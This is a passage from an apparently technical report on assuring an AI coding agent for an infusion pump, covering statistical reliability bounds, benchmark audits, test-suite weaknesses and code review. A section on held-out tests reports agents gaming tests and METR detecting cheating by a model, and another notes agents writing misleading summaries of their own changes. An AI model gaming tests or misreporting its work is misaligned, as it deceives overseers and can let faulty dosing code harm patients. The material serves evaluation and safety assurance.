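If y is the claimed limit and x is the doubt about it, the bound is x + y − xy. An expert could justify a figure of 10⁻³ by being 99.91% confident that the true probability is below 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues recall that, at one stage of the Sizewell B assessment, the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in 10⁻⁴ made it safe to claim 10⁻³. Their formula shows how much confidence that step needs, but nobody at Sizewell had stated how confident they were.

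The bound is very pessimistic before testing, since few engineers would believe there is a 1% chance that an alarm never works. With the same initial belief, fifty failure-free demands rule out the worst possibilities and lower the bound from 0.011 to about 0.00107. More testing brings the bound closer to 0.001 but never below it, because the expert has not expressed any belief about smaller values.

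An expert can get below that limit by assigning some probability to the software having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think the absence of faults is plausible for software with a simple function and design, backed by some formal proof. As failure-free demands accumulate, the expert's confidence that the software has no faults rises towards certainty.

An initial belief that the software may be free of faults can justify a much stronger claim from the same test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the pump's air alarm is free of faults, and the alarm then passes 4,600 representative demands. The chance that it fails on the next demand is at most about 1 in 16,500, however often a faulty version might fail. Without the initial belief, the same test supports an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the chance of failure per demand, with 99% confidence.

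This argument could reasonably apply to the alarm, which only has to compare a sensor reading with a threshold and stop the motor. The agent has already got 50 of 1,000 changes wrong, so nobody could make the same argument that it is perfect. Prior evidence of this kind can therefore support a claim about a small piece of released code, whoever wrote it, but not about the agent's next change. The even odds also need a justification, and an agent's own assurance that its code is correct does not provide it.

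### Careless claims that software is "proven in use"

Manufacturers often want to use a product's operating history in place of tests. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a typical case in which a client wants to run SIL 3 software on an operating system that has logged about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. The formula requires only 30 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

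Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the formula does not apply in most such cases. It requires that the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, that someone noticed every failure, and that the probability of failure stays constant. A run of an operating system, for example, lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its exact sequence of inputs probably never repeats. Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could show that a future use will match the recorded one.

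A small difference between the recorded use and the new use is enough to invalidate the numbers. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the recorded use but occasionally occurs in the new use, the old record contains no sign of the problem. Hidden dependencies are another danger. One moderately critical program soon stopped working as intended when its assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although its developer had assured them that it did not depend on GPS signals.

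Ladkin and Littlewood think the conditions are realistic for many protection functions, which start from the same state, respond to one demand and then reset. But Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, regard a constant probability of failure as an unwarranted assumption for most software, although it might hold for a simple interlock that stores nothing between uses. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without failure, and then fails on 29 February 2020.

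Running many copies at once does not solve this problem. The fleet of 10,000 pumps would log 40 million hours in the year to 28 February 2028, enough to claim fewer than one failure in 13 million hours with 95% confidence. If the software had the leap-day fault, every pump in use could still fail on the morning of 29 February.

Such examples show how hard the conditions are to meet, but they do not refute the formula. A year without a 29 February is not a representative sample of the dates on which the pumps will run, so the claim does not meet Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions.

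Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on formal methods, better requirements and established development standards. They point out that in nearly 30 years no passenger aircraft has been destroyed in an accident attributed to DO-178B software failing to implement its requirements correctly. This record is impressive, but it is also a claim from past use, and it is about the process human teams use to develop software, not about a particular product.

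### What a fair trial of an agent requires

The formula assumes that the agent's chance of failure stays the same during testing and in later use, that the trials are independent, and that someone judges each result correctly. The agent's behavior can still vary from one trial to the next, just as coin tosses vary but repeated tossing can measure the chance of heads.

The tasks have to come from the agent's own operational profile. The pump's manufacturer would naturally use a random sample of real dosing requests. A trial on public benchmark tasks, or on whichever requests are easiest to check, does not support a claim about dosing changes. Running each of six requests 600 times also does not count as 3,600 trials for this purpose, because an agent that always solves those six could fail every time on a seventh.

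Mistakes can also come in groups. If the agent assumes that a file records body weight in kilograms when it uses grams, it may get every change to that file wrong. A hundred changes to one file then count as far fewer than a hundred independent trials. Trials also become dependent when the agent carries notes from one task to the next, but the manufacturer can prevent this by starting each task afresh. It can't fully remove the dependence created by the repository, because each merged change alters the code the agent works on next.

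The judge of correctness is probably the hardest requirement to meet. If the judge misses one faulty change in ten, regardless of the type of fault, the manufacturer can compensate by running about 4,000 trials instead of 3,600. If the judge misses half, the manufacturer needs about 7,200. But no number of trials helps with a type of fault that the judge never detects. For example, if the judge has no test for infants under a kilogram, the agent could round body weights in every dosing change and every change would still pass.

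False alarms also matter, because a judge that wrongly rejects one correct change in 1,000 would leave even a perfect agent with only a 3% chance of a clean run of 3,594. Engineers can re-examine each rejected change and correct a false alarm, but nothing prompts them to re-examine a change whose fault the judge missed. A judge therefore has to be very good at detecting faults, and the manufacturer has to test it separately on changes with known faults.

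### Why the evidence expires

Evidence from a trial applies only to the version tested. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software during a trial means starting again, unless the engineers can justify still counting the earlier data.

This rule limits what field records can show about software that changes often. If the manufacturer releases a new version every month, the fleet logs about 3.3 million hours on each. If those hours are failure-free, they support a failure rate below 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence, but by then the next version has replaced the one tested. With one release a year, the record could support a bound 12 times lower. In both cases, patients would have used the pumps while the evidence was accumulating.

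The agent's version includes everything that can affect the code it writes. A new model may have different weaknesses. A changed prompt can lead the same model to interpret a request differently, and a new search tool can lead it to different files. The agent's normal dosing work would take 15 years to supply the evidence, and no agent is likely to stay unchanged that long. The manufacturer would have to run a separate trial on a large set of realistic tasks and repeat it after each material change.

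Old results still provide some evidence about a new agent if it resembles the old one, but doubt about the resemblance soon dominates. Suppose that the old agent certainly met the limit of one wrong change in 1,200 and that ten earlier upgrades all kept within that limit. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that the next upgrade also does so is 11 in 12. With the remaining 1-in-12 doubt, Bishop and colleagues' bound gives a failure probability of up to 8.4%, against a requirement of 0.083%. If the new agent then gets 300 representative changes right, the bound falls to 0.094%.

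A few hundred new trials could therefore restore most of the lost confidence, but only if the manufacturer had already shown that each of the ten earlier versions met the limit, which takes about 3,600 trials per version. A few hundred would not be enough for a first agent or one with a patchy record.

### Recording the claim in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can keep a test result from outliving the conditions that made it valid. Ladkin and Littlewood want a safety case that relies on statistics to document why the formula's conditions hold, as well as the operating history. Bishop and colleagues add that every claim should come with a stated level of confidence. For the pump's agent, the entries could look like this:

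| Entry | What the manufacturer records | What makes the entry expire |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most one dosing change in 1,200 is wrong, with 95% confidence | A stricter risk target or a larger number of changes |
| Agent | Exact model version, prompt, tools and permissions | A change to any of them |
| Tasks | How engineers sampled the dosing requests | New kinds of request, new pump hardware or a reorganised repository |
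| Judge | How engineers decided whether a change was correct, and how many known faults they caught | Discovery of a fault that the judge missed |
| Result | 3,594 trials without a wrong change | A wrong change in later use, which requires a new calculation |

The case must also specify what happens when an entry expires. If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the manufacturer could stop autonomous dosing changes until the new version passes its trial, while the agent keeps working on the training pages. This is impossible if the supplier replaces models without notice, so the manufacturer would need a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees a warning before any change.

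## What does a passing test suite show about a change?

Most trials of coding agents use a test suite to judge whether a change is correct. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A pass therefore shows only that the code gave the expected results on a sample of the inputs it can receive.

Wrong code can pass a test suite if no test uses an input that triggers the fault, or if a test checks for the wrong result. Correct code can fail if a test checks for something the task didn't require.

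### A dose limit that passes its tests

Suppose the infusion pump must refuse any dose above 5 µg/kg/min for patients who weigh 10 kg or less, and above 20 µg/kg/min for heavier patients. An agent writes this function and two tests:

```python
def dose_limit(weight_kg):
    if weight_kg < 10:
        return 5
    return 20

def test_infant():
    assert dose_limit(4) == 5

def test_adult():
    assert dose_limit(70) == 20
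```

Both tests pass and together achieve full statement and decision coverage. But the code uses "less than" where the specification requires "less than or equal to", so a child who weighs exactly 10 kg gets the adult limit. If a nurse then types 15 instead of 1.5, the pump accepts the dose.

If nurses can enter weights from 0.5 to 150 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, the function has 1,496 possible inputs, and the suite covers two of them. A test with a random weight would have a 1 in 1,496 chance of exposing the fault. A tester who reads the specification would try 10 kg first, because programmers often make mistakes at limits. The choice of tests can therefore matter more than the number of tests.

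Another test might require the pump to display "Dose too high", although nobody specified the wording. It would then reject the agent's correct code for displaying "Dose above limit". The manufacturer would lose time on this mistake, whereas a faulty change that the suite accepts can reach patients. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel in an agent's overall score, so the score can look about right even if both are common.

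### Tests that reject correct code

Much of the evidence on both mistakes comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a reported problem and the code as it was before the project's developers fixed it. It passes if its change satisfies the tests that came with the developers' fix and breaks none of the older ones. The agent doesn't see these tests.

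In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark.

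In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the developers' own solution. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three problems.

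A model can also pass a task on this benchmark by remembering the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought were almost impossible to solve from the description. GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the developers' fixes, probably because they had seen them in training.

OpenAI organised the audit and had an interest in the result, since it selected tasks that its own model had failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, also rates it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. It had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks had errors.

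OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew this advice in July. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

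The engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents found them in 4.1%. A company that relies on AI to find gaps in its tests may therefore miss some that people would notice.

Another company, Datacurve, measured both kinds of mistake on 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, an agent that got 60% of its changes right would score only 49%, and 7% of the changes that passed would be wrong. The rates need independent confirmation because an AI judge decided which solutions were correct and Datacurve was comparing SWE-bench Pro with its own benchmark.

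### Tests that accept wrong code

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered tasks that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead took 11,041 passing solutions from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard and ran them against stronger tests, written with GPT-5's help.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the solutions, or one in five. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The harder tasks in SWE-bench Pro did not have better tests. On a sample of 150 of them, scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

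Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in two stages. They first added tests for code around the change that the existing tests did not execute. They then asked the model for plausible but wrong solutions that passed every existing test, and wrote new tests to reject them. Their initial tests, before either stage, exposed wrong solutions in 190 of the 500 tasks. The added coverage raised this only to 198, but the tests written to reject wrong solutions raised it to 251.

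When they examined 100 of the rejected solutions, they found 47 that used the wrong logic, 35 that handled the main case but missed others, and only seven with a mistake at a boundary like the one in the dose limit. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), attributes 36.4% of the solutions it classed as certainly incorrect to faulty extra changes by the agents. Unrequested edits are therefore a useful warning sign.

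Some of the rejections by the stronger tests may be unfair. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details of the developers' solution, and had to repair those tests. Without those tasks, the tests rejected 1,683 solutions, or 15%. Among the remaining examples, a new test rejected 25 solutions because they did not convert numeric passwords to text. This is also debatable, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, called only for a change in how the program passes on a password. An auditor might say that the test checks for unrequested behaviour.

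These numbers also give a rough estimate of what share of faulty changes the original tests caught. Thirty agents made 15,000 attempts at the 500 tasks. Of these, 3,959 failed the original tests and another 2,184 failed only the stronger tests. If all of these failed attempts were faulty, the original tests caught 64% of the faulty changes.

The earlier pump calculation assumed that the tests catch 80% of faulty changes. If they caught 64%, about nine faulty changes a month would get past them instead of five. The 64% is too high if some of the 3,959 failures were correct code or if some wrong solutions passed the stronger tests. It is too low if the stronger tests rejected correct solutions.

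### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench Verified test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

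Reviewers disagree even about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline, so an agent whose changes maintainers accepted for 34% of the tasks got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged the change on about 23%. Maintainers would therefore have merged roughly two in five of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, compared with about two in three of the human-written ones.

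Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A rejection therefore does not always mean that the code was wrong. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its changes passed without fixing the problem. Maintainers objected only to the quality of many Claude Opus 4 changes on tasks where the older model had failed the tests. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

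The 24-point gap is therefore not an escape rate. An untidy dose calculation that gives the right flow doesn't harm a patient, although it makes later faults harder to spot. The pump's manufacturer would need to count only the changes that don't work or that break something else, and to allow for faults the maintainers missed.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable changes. They had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR expects that better prompts could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. Other choices favoured the agents, since METR removed leftover debugging files and told maintainers to ignore missing tests. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

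In a smaller check, maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. This error rate is far lower than the audits suggest, but METR did not choose these changes at random.

The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks and the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark came out in June, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

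These scores don't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A change scores zero if it fails any mandatory criterion and gets a partial or full mark otherwise. Tests and an AI grader apply the criteria, whereas maintainers reviewed each change in METR's study. Some mandatory criteria concern style. For example, Opus 4.8 consistently failed one task because it mixed two ways of printing a warning, although both behave identically.

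FrontierCode supports METR's finding that agents often fall short of what maintainers want, but it doesn't show how often the agents' code is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates a later version "Not enough info", and Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "<" replaced by "<=". The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original program.

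mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (mutants killed + mutants that survive)

Engineers leave out mutants that behave exactly like the original, because no test could kill them.

In the dose-limit function, the adult test kills a mutant that returns 21 instead of 20. A mutant that uses "<=" instead of "<" survives because neither test tries 10 kg. An engineer writing the missing test has to look up the limit for a 10 kg child in the specification, which shows that the mutant is right and the agent's code is wrong. The tool can't determine this because it has no access to the hospital's requirements.

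Research on human-written software has generally found mutation scores more informative than coverage. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites evidence that coverage is only weakly related to how many faults a test suite detects once suite size is accounted for, and that suites that kill more mutants tend to find more real faults.

For AI-written tests, the value of coverage and mutation scores depends on whether the code is already correct. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, some coverage measures and mutation scores helped show which models' tests would catch bugs. When they worked from the buggy code, coverage was unreliable, and mutation testing did not apply because it requires every test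 to pass on the original program, which rules out the tests that expose the bug.

A high mutation score is therefore better evidence that the pump's tests will catch changes that break existing functions than that a new dosing function is correct.

Simple mutants are often too easy to kill. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes how to get harder ones by showing a model the existing tests and asking it for faults they would miss. On two collections of small Python problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of the resulting mutants passed all the basic tests but failed larger test suites, which confirmed that they were faulty. The pump's manufacturer could use this method to find gaps in its tests before an agent's mistake exposes them.

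### Rules instead of examples

In property-based testing, an engineer states a rule that must hold for all inputs, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. The rule for the dose limit could be that every weight up to and including 10 kg gives a limit of 5. There are only 1,496 possible weights, so the tool could try them all and would find the fault at 10 kg.

A metamorphic test checks how two results relate to each other, so it works even when nobody knows the correct result in advance. For example, the pump's flow should double if the patient's weight doubles and everything else stays the same. Code that rounds weight to the nearest kilogram fails this test for weights of 0.6 kg and 1.2 kg, because it gives both infants the same flow. The test would not detect a missing factor of 60 in the formula, since the wrong flow would also double. The manufacturer would need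 at least one independently calculated flow to catch that error.

Fuzzing requires even less knowledge of the intended behaviour. A tool sends the program many random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and invalid memory accesses. This suits code that reads messages from a hospital network. Fuzzing would not find the wrong dose limit, because the function returns 20 without any of these failures.

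### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

An agent that misreads a specification can repeat the misreading in its tests. The agent that wrote the dose-limit function might add a test requiring `dose_limit(10)` to equal 20. This test checks the weight at which the code is wrong, but the code passes because the expected value is wrong too.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often this happens. They count a fault as triggered if a test makes the program give a wrong result, and as detected if the test also flags that result as wrong. Five models wrote 233,300 programs for short Python tasks, and 73,785 behaved differently from a reference solution. Hamidi and colleagues kept 6,066 whose faults were hard to find, meaning that fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered them.

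AI-written suites chosen for high coverage or a high mutation score triggered between 32% and 39% of these faults but detected only 1–2%. The tests often reached the fault but did not assert the correct behaviour. In a further experiment, the models wrote new expected results from the task description without seeing the faulty code. This raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average and, in the best case, from 1% to 28.6%.

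The 1–2% applies only to harder faults, because Hamidi and colleagues left out the easy ones. About 16% of all the faulty programs failed more than 99% of the tests. The models were also mostly small, cheap ones, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. But the faults that escape the pump's checks will mostly be hard ones, and a suite written from the code seems to be weakest at catching those.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) is more favourable. It compared tests by Claude with two collections of human-written tests and found them broadly comparable on four measures, two of which used mutation testing. Both studies can be right, because mutation testing starts from code that passes its tests and measures whether a suite detects a new fault, while Hamidi and colleagues measured whether it detects a fault that is already there.

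The choice of model also matters more than the prompt. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared four prompts and ten model configurations on 100 Python classes and found that the model's effect on mutation scores was about 3.9 times the prompt's.

Many tests that agents add to real projects check very little. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 edits to test files in pull requests by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained either no explicit check of the result or only a weak one. Banik classified the edits by their text, so an edit that adjusts a test's set-up could count as weak even if the rest of the file checks the result properly. Reviewers seem aware of the risk. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 79.5% of reviewers would accept added tests without further explanation if a person had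 written them, but only 61.5% would if an AI had.

One easy safeguard is to run an agent's new tests on the old code. If the agent has fixed a fault, at least one of its tests should fail without the fix. FrontierCode includes this check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' attempts to make programs faster, found that in 17 of 28 merged changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code. Such tests can show that a change preserved the program's behaviour, but not that it made the program faster. Of 30 merged changes that the researchers measured, nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower.

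The pump's manufacturer can let an agent write test inputs, which takes little effort and often produces inputs that run the relevant code. For dosing functions, the expected results should come from the specification, through either an engineer's calculation or the executable model of the formula described earlier.

### Held-out tests and agents that game them

When an agent retries until its tests pass, those tests are no longer an independent check of its work. A manufacturer can keep some tests hidden and run them only on the finished change. If an agent passes nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones, it has probably fitted its code to the tests it could see.

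Hidden tests lose their value as the agent receives feedback from them. If the manufacturer reports that the function fails at 10 kg, the agent can correct that one case and leave a similar fault elsewhere. Judging the revised change with new hidden tests is safer. A hidden suite can still be incomplete, as it was in the study by Yu and colleagues, where the agents could not see the benchmark's tests.

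Some agents satisfy the tests without doing the task. This can distort a score enormously, as METR found when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Its estimate depended on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
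|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its work were the same. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out left METR without data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

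In a trial of the pump's agent, the manufacturer should count attempts to game the tests as failures, because the hospital would not get the function it asked for. These attempts will not show up in the test results, so someone has to inspect the change and the record of how the agent produced it. If an agent gamed the tests on one dosing change in 500 and nobody noticed, it would exceed the pump's limit of one wrong change in 1,200 while passing every test.

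## How many faults does review catch, by people and by AI?

After a change passes its tests, a reviewer is usually the last to look at it before it enters the main code. The infusion pump example has assumed so far that reviewers catch half of the faulty changes that reach them. Measuring the real share requires changes with known faults. METR's maintainers turned down about three in five AI-written changes that had passed the tests, but nobody knew how many faulty changes they accepted.

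### Human review when volume doubles

People who read code can find faults that testing has missed. In a 1980s experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), programmers wrote six versions of one program. After these had passed their acceptance tests, further testing found five faults and code inspection found another six, according to the UCLA team's figures, quoted in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults were left. There seem to be no experiments that plant known faults in AI-written code and count how many of them people find, so it is also uncertain how much large changes, haste or fatigue reduce that number.

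The evidence is better on how much attention people give to each change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests and the AI use of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

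| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. Total volume grew 3.1 times because the company also had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Because volume grew and review coverage fell, the number of changes no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

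The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many as before without a comment. Reviewers were no quicker to approve AI-written changes than others. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge.

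### Why a flat revert rate proves little

The share of changes that engineers reversed fell slightly, whereas it might have risen if weaker review had let many more faults through. The share of pull requests that developers merged also changed little, falling from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not show that reviewers still caught the same share of faults.

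One reason is that the share of faulty changes may have fallen while review became weaker. If 5% of changes are faulty and review misses a tenth of them, faulty changes that get through make up 0.5% of all changes. If a better model halves the faulty share to 2.5% but review now misses a fifth, that figure is still 0.5%. Much stronger coding models came out during the study, so this is a realistic possibility.

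Engineers can also correct a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one, and AI makes the new change easy to write. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use recorded in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown by a factor of 1.4 and bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all changes. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring.

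Finally, as with Google's rollback figures, reverts count only the faults that someone has noticed.

### How trust in the author lowers detection

A reviewer who expects a change to be correct may not check it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers, apparently language models, checked briefs that could contain a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3% when it was really 30%, 29 of 40 reviews looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. Every review that looked up the relevant line corrected the figure, so the errors got through because reviewers didn't check for them, not because they were unable to correct them.

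It is unclear how closely people resemble these reviewers, but they would have good reason to trust a very good agent. Suppose the pump's agent reached the required 99.92%. Of its 12,000 changes a year, ten would be faulty and tests would stop eight, leaving two for reviewers to find among almost 12,000. A reviewer who handled 20 changes a day would see a faulty one about every 300 working days. The manufacturer can't assume that this reviewer would still catch half of the faulty changes.

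A misleading description of a change can cause reviewers to miss faults. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study of AI code review in which removing the misleading information restored detection, but warning about it did not. Agents usually write the summaries of their own changes, so a manufacturer could have reviewers read the code before the summary.

### What AI reviewers find

The most realistic test of AI reviewers uses faults that got into real projects. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, started from problems in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of open-source Python fixes described earlier. For each fix, they found the pull request that had last changed the repaired lines and asked AI reviewers to examine it. A reviewer scored a hit if at least one of its comments identified the fault that people later fixed.

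The test covered 174 faults and nine AI reviewers. Four models, each used with two methods, made up eight of the reviewers. The methods were a single review and a review that the model then criticised and revised. The ninth reviewer was Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product.

The best two reviewers found about a third of the faults. Both revised their own reviews, one using GPT-5.2 and the other the smaller GPT-5-mini. They found 46% and 49% of the severe faults. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would greatly overestimate it as a safeguard.

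These rates could be too low, because the last person to change a line may only have reformatted it, in which case the fault isn't in the pull request under review. They could also be too high, because Pereira and colleagues first used a model to discard faults it classified as undetectable from the code. Some of these well-known faults may also have been in the reviewing models' training data. None of the models is among today's strongest, so a newer one might find more.

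The rates are still useful for the pump because each fault had already got past its project's tests and whatever review the project carried out. The pump manufacturer's reviewers, too, see only changes that have passed the tests. A reviewer that found a third of the ten faulty changes that reach it each month would miss almost seven, and one that found 8.1% would miss about nine.

Planted faults can make reviewers look better than real faults do. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of hardware designs, which engineers write in code much like software. The models rarely missed bugs overall, but tests with real faults revealed some misses that tests with artificial faults did not. A manufacturer that tests its reviewers should use real faults from its own records where it can.

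### False alarms

*RTLReviewBench* found that models routinely rejected correct hardware designs, and did so more often than they accepted faulty ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models reviewing software also often concluded that correct code did not meet its requirements, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse. The models' explanations did not always reliably indicate whether their verdicts were right. In the hardware tests, asking a model to reason before giving its verdict helped most.

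Because most changes are correct, even a modest false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real faults caught. Of the 1,000 changes that the pump's agent submits each month, 950 correct and ten faulty ones pass the tests. If an AI reviewer catches half of the faulty ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones, it rejects 100 changes, of which only five are faulty.

A person who checks each rejection will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20 and may start to dismiss the rejections. If the agent instead revises its code after every rejection, it will rewrite 95 correct changes. At its usual error rate of 5%, almost five of those rewrites would be faulty, about as many faults as the reviewer caught. About one of the faulty rewrites would pass the tests.

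*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Some of the unused AI suggestions may have been correct but too minor to act on. The AI suggestions that developers did adopt increased the code's length and complexity more than the human ones did.

### NVIDIA's AI reviewer under ISO 26262

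*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes how NVIDIA is deciding how far it may rely on an AI tool that reviews the software requirements of DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles. The tool checks whether the requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down into smaller ones. It does not review code, but an error it misses in a requirement can become a systematic fault in the code.

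NVIDIA's tool could miss an error in a safety requirement, so Di Miscio and Saracino put it in the higher of the two impact classes that ISO 26262 uses to set a tool confidence level. They claim high confidence that other steps would prevent or detect such a miss. From these two ratings, they expect a level of TCL1, at which the tool needs no qualification.

Several restrictions support that claim. The tool can't edit requirements, an engineer decides what to do about each finding, and nobody may use its results as the only evidence that a requirement is adequate. NVIDIA also tunes it to raise too many alarms rather than too few, because it considers an unnecessary second look less harmful than a hidden defect.

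The confidence in other steps needs proof. Di Miscio and Saracino say that NVIDIA has tens of millions of pairs of documents to compare, which would take people tens of thousands of working days. If people can't examine everything, they will probably look hardest where the tool has raised an alarm, and errors it misses will get less attention. The two engineers list this complacency among the risks, but they give no detection rates for the tool or its users. The expected TCL1 is NVIDIA's own assessment, and it would be more convincing if the company measured how many errors people still find in requirements that the tool has passed.

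### When tests and reviewers miss the same faults

The number of faulty changes that escape from the pump's manufacturer depends on how many reviewers catch among those that tests miss. Tests miss ten of the agent's 50 faulty changes a month. If reviewers catch half of all faulty changes, and are just as likely to catch the ones that tests miss, five escape. If reviewers overlook nine in ten of the faulty changes that tests miss, nine escape.

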